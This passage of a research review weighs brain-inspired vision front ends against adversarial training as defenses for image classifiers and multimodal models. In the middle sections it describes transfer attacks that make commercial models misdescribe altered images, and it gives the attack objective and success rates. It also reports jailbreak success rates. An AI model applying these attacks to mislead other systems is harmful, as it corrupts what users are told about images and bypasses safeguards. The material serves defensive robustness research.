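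*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained language models that detect spam. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10 percent grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.6}$, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. This computation fell from about 0.3 to 0.03 percent of that used for the original training across the sizes tested. These models were pretrained on large amounts of text, while Bartoldson and colleagues trained image networks from scratch, so the percentages may not carry over to vision. No model reached the 10 percent target when trained against a weaker attack.

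### The case for the biological route

A biological front end needs no adversarial examples in training, so it is not fitted to one kind of attack. Piper and colleagues found gains at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, at an L2 budget of 0.6, where EVNet raised accuracy from 1.8 to 48.0 percent, and at an L1 budget of 160, where it raised accuracy from 1.7 to 44.5 percent. This is good evidence of protection across norms, but only against small changes. The network adversarially trained only against L-infinity attacks was still slightly more accurate than EVNet on average over all twelve attacks.

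The front ends also lose less clean accuracy on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, VOneNet lost 2.5 points and EVNet 5.0, compared with 13.0 for adversarial training at 4/255. Across the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points on average. On CIFAR-10, however, Su and Kempe's V1 network had nearly the same clean accuracy as their adversarially trained one, and R-Blur had slightly lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network it was compared with.

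EVNet's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures was 41.9 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for the ordinary network and 32.5 percent for the adversarially trained one. EVNet's gain over the ordinary network was largest for noise, where accuracy rose from 29.2 to 39.6 percent, but on weather effects it fell from 36.1 to 30.6. Data augmentation is a stronger competitor here than adversarial training. A plain ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation method PRIME reached 52.6 percent, and adding EVNet's front end raised this only to 53.2. Adversarial training did slightly better than EVNet on drawings, cartoons and other unusual renderings, with 39.5 percent compared with 38.1.

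Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although it does badly in fog. In their example with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network was 74.4 percent accurate, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0 and 38.8 percent.

### Adding a component to adversarial training

Adversarial training usually improves a brain-inspired network, as it did for MPD-SGR and for the sparse coding networks of Teti and colleagues. A designer also needs to know whether the brain-inspired component improves a network that is already adversarially trained.

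The table gives robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks with and without an added component. The two mechanisms without a biological origin, MeanSparse and the neural ODE block, resemble brain-inspired ones, and their figures come from RobustBench. MeanSparse suppresses small variations around each feature's average, somewhat like the threshold in sparse coding. The neural ODE block lets features evolve toward a stable state, like the settling layers described earlier. The weight-noise row uses 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, and the others use CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

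| Added component | Without it | With it, first test | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 43.6 | 50.7 | 0.2 |
| Noise in the weights | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| Neural ODE block | 66.6 | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Feedback, CNN-F | 42.3 | 48.9 | – |

Every component appeared to help at first, but in the five cases with a stronger test, the network was less robust with the component than without it. For MeanSparse, the stronger test was a version of PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE block, it only added images made to fool the original network. These cases may be worse than average, because researchers tend to re-test defenses that look suspicious. Still, they show that a gain of a few points over adversarial training means little until someone has adapted the attack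 to the defense. CNN-F, which gained 6.6 points, has not passed such a test.

A useful next experiment would adversarially train a ResNet-50 at 4/255 with and without a V1 front end. The training attack would have to average over the front end's noise, or the network might learn to resist only a weak attack. Ten draws at each of ten steps would require 100 attack passes per batch instead of ten, so the front end would no longer save any computation. It would be worth using only if it raised robust accuracy, or kept robust accuracy the same with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

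## Deciding whether to pursue this route for frontier AI systems

Frontier models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about images in free text, so an attacker can try to elicit a false description instead of a wrong label. Open multimodal models usually have an image encoder that turns the image into features and a language model that processes those features along with the user's text. Many use CLIP's image encoder.

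A brain-inspired component would have to work inside a large transformer already trained on hundreds of millions of images. The model would still have to read documents and describe scenes as well as it did before, and the component would have to withstand attackers who optimize an image to change the model's text output.

### How easily altered images fool current models

Nobody outside the companies can compute gradients through a commercial model, so attackers use public encoders as stand-ins. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, changed each source picture $x$ so that its features resembled those of an unrelated target picture:

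$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_m D\left(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is one of five public encoders and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of features. The attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. Jia and colleagues then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures.

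| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat more robust than their predecessors, but a better attack more than cancelled the improvement. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, using a different attack. Cleaning the image first helped only partly. On 100 sampled pairs and six commercial models, six cleaning methods lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5 to 68.8 percent, and the best lowered it to 58.7 percent.

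The threshold of 0.5 is lenient because the two descriptions need only share roughly the same subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a different attack, measured at a threshold of 0.9, succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 4.0 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers can therefore often make a model describe the wrong subject, but they rarely get a close match to the target's description. Researchers normally test models through APIs, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also describing an altered image of a panda as a dog in their ordinary browser versions.

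Attacks developed on stand-in models are a poor test of a new defense, because they work best on encoders that resemble the stand-ins. In a small preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found that images made to mislead shopping agents succeeded 82 percent of the time against a CLIP encoder, but only 45 percent against SigLIP and 39 percent against InternViT, neither of which imitates the brain. An encoder with a simulated V1 might therefore look robust only because it differs from the stand-ins. A fair test would give the attacker the encoder's gradients, or at least include a copy of the encoder among the stand-ins.

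### Putting a biological component into a transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information in repeated rounds. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) added two modules to each round. One mixes every token with its neighbors at three scales, and the other selects which tokens the round will process. The remaining tokens skip the round unchanged.

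With about half the tokens selected, the network was 81.9 percent accurate on a 100-class version of ImageNet and needed 35 percent fewer arithmetic operations than DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer that was 80.9 percent accurate. Akkaya and colleagues report an average improvement of 27 percent over twelve attacks and a random-noise test, without adversarial training, but that average does not give robust accuracy at any particular budget. The selection is also all-or-nothing, so an attacker needs BPDA and could use the same smooth substitute that the designers used in training. The network imitates the eye only loosely, because every token gets the same three scales wherever the network "looks." The extra convolutions may also matter more than the selection.

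No published study seems to have put a brain-inspired component into a CLIP-like encoder or a multimodal model and then tested it against pixel attacks. The best-tested front ends, VOneNet and EVNet, are for convolutional networks. Moving them to a pretrained transformer would require further training, because the transformer was trained on patches of ordinary pixels rather than V1 responses.

The front end also depends on an assumption about how much of the visual field a picture covers. When Piper and colleagues adapted the V1 block to 64-pixel pictures, they reduced the assumed field of view from 8 degrees to 2 and halved the spacing of the filter grid. A multimodal model receives street scenes, screenshots and scanned pages, and no single setting suits them all. For example, fixed filters and noise that preserve a dog's outline could erase small print on a scanned page.

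### The proposal to learn robustness from the brain

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for this route in their research roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They argue that adversarial examples are defined by a difference between machines and people, so studying biological perception is a plausible way to look for a solution.

Their main proposal for vision is the sensory digital twin, a large network trained to predict how neurons respond to any picture. A shared core computes features, and each neuron has its own readout. Researchers could run unlimited experiments on the twin, work out how it forms stable representations, and build the same computations into AI systems. They could also use its cleaned-up responses as training targets, as Li and colleagues did on a small scale with mice.

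To estimate the data needed, Mineault and colleagues fitted a curve to results from ten studies:

$$\text{explained variance} = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

Here $t$ is recording time and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The curves reach 80 percent of the explainable variance after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with current electrodes lasts 3 or 4 hours, so reaching that level in V4 would require implants or several days of recording.

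The project is harder than those figures suggest, because they apply to ordinary pictures similar to the training set and to predictions for individual neurons. A defense would use the shared core, which learns much more slowly than the readout. In the mouse data, the slope $a$ was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. Researchers can pool recordings from many animals to train the core, but good predictions on ordinary pictures would not guarantee that the core had captured whatever resists an attack.

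Mineault and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial "brain," a small teacher network that they adversarially trained on simple one-dimensional signals. They then trained a student network to match the teacher's internal responses to clean examples. With the smallest dataset and an attack budget of 0.16, a student trained without matching was 45 percent accurate under attack. Matching raised this to 62 percent, but adversarial training alone reached 68 percent. Combining the two added at most one point. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's responses.

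The experiment supports part of the proposal, since a student can inherit robustness without seeing an attack. But the teacher was robust by construction and supplied unlimited data, and adversarial training still worked better. The roadmap describes the direct path from neural data to robust networks as "rather narrow", and its authors are more hopeful about new algorithms inspired by the brain. As far as they knew, nobody had trained a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then attacked it. They recommend recording neural responses to adversarial images, measuring human robustness in large online experiments, and comparing brain-trained networks with the best existing defenses rather than with undefended networks.

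The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap, according to the summary post *NeuroAI for AI safety*. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* now offers funding for brain-based safety research and reviews applications quarterly. The robustness literature does not yet include new recordings on the proposed scale.

### The case for general methods

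In machine learning, general methods with more data and computation have usually overtaken systems with hand-built structure. Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, are an example. If this pattern holds, a simulated V1 might help a small network but would become unnecessary, or hinder the network, as it grew.

Supporters of the biological route can reply that ordinary scaling has not made models robust to adversarial attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that pretraining on larger datasets did not improve robustness unless it included adversarial training, and that a larger transformer could be less robust than a smaller one. The attack success rates against current commercial models show that much larger systems are still vulnerable.

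But adversarial training is also a general method, and it scales. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) connected several robust encoders to CLIP's feature space and attacked them with perturbations of up to 1/255. The encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data were consistently more robust than those trained only on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trains both CLIP and the multimodal model built on it.

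Developers also have a much cheaper option. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compare two ways to make an existing CLIP encoder robust. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures with the correct class names. FARE, their own method, ignores the labels and keeps the features of an attacked picture close to those that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gives the clean one:

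$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The new encoder produces nearly the same features for clean pictures as the original, so developers can put it into a finished multimodal model without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2 percent of the computation that CLIP originally needed. The table shows average scores for LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The averages are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100.

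| Image encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

These gains were measured under white-box attacks on a complete multimodal model, and no brain-inspired component has been tested this way. The defended models still lose accuracy, both on clean pictures and under attack. Training FARE at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's clean score on questions about text in pictures from 37.1 to 27.6. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the version trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6 percent of clean pictures, 44.6 percent under attack at 2/255 and 18.6 percent at 4/255, while attacks on commercial models use 16/255.

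Another objection is that many attacks don't involve the visual front end. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that text-only attacks got past GPT-5's safeguards in 18.7 percent of attempts. Even within CLIP, a robust image encoder doesn't protect the text encoder, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains separately. Other attacks use images but don't depend on small pixel changes. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested a varied set of multimodal jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its own rules, and they succeeded 38.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. If a picture contains a harmful instruction that people can read, a model with human-like vision will read it too.

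A defender can reasonably argue that protecting against one kind of attack is still useful. A more ambitious argument is that brain-like vision might also help a model resist misleading text. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how well the image encoders of 12 open multimodal models predicted human fMRI responses, then pressed each model to give up correct answers about pictures. Models that better matched early visual cortex abandoned correct answers less often (correlation −0.44), but the overall brain match showed no significant relationship.

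This is weak support. With only 12 models, a correlation must usually be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant, although the paper's resampling method gave an interval that just excluded zero. Of the 30 correlations between six brain regions and five kinds of pressure, one was significant, which is about what chance would produce. The models also differed in many other ways, and nobody changed an encoder's brain match to test its effect.

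### Three different reasons to invest

**A deployable defense.** The evidence that biological components would help with this goal is poor. FARE takes little compute, works with existing models and has remained robust under strong attacks at 4/255, while the best biological front end keeps 3 percent accuracy at that budget on ImageNet. A modest experiment could still change this assessment. Researchers could train two encoders with the FARE loss and the same computation, one with a biological component and one without, and average the training attack over any noise. They should then test the complete multimodal model with white-box attacks, and with transferred attacks at 16/255. A larger trial would be justified if the biological component adds several points of accuracy at 4/255 across repeated training runs, with no extra loss of accuracy on small text. If the gain disappears under an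 adapted attack, there is no reason to pretrain at CLIP's scale.

**Brain-inspired defenses have a better record as a source of hypotheses**, because an idea can be useful even if the original component is not. VOneNet led researchers to study how internal noise hides small perturbations, and Su and Kempe then got more robustness from a front end that used no monkey data. The recordings that Mineault and colleagues recommend would be worth funding for this purpose, especially if researchers attack many neurons at once. The aim would be to find a population response that stays stable under attacks that fool adversarially trained networks. More investment would be justified if a network trained to reproduce that response became more robust than one trained to copy the best artificial network.

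If the goal is a better model of the brain, adversarial training already helps without any neural data. Bok and colleagues found that robust versions of CLIP were easier to decode from fMRI, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training raised one encoder's agreement with human judgments of image similarity from 68.2 to 74.0 percent. Digital twins would be valuable to neuroscientists even if they never protected a commercial model. Projects to build them should therefore compete for neuroscience funding on how well the twins predict responses in new animals, including responses to adversarial images designed to distinguish between models of vision.
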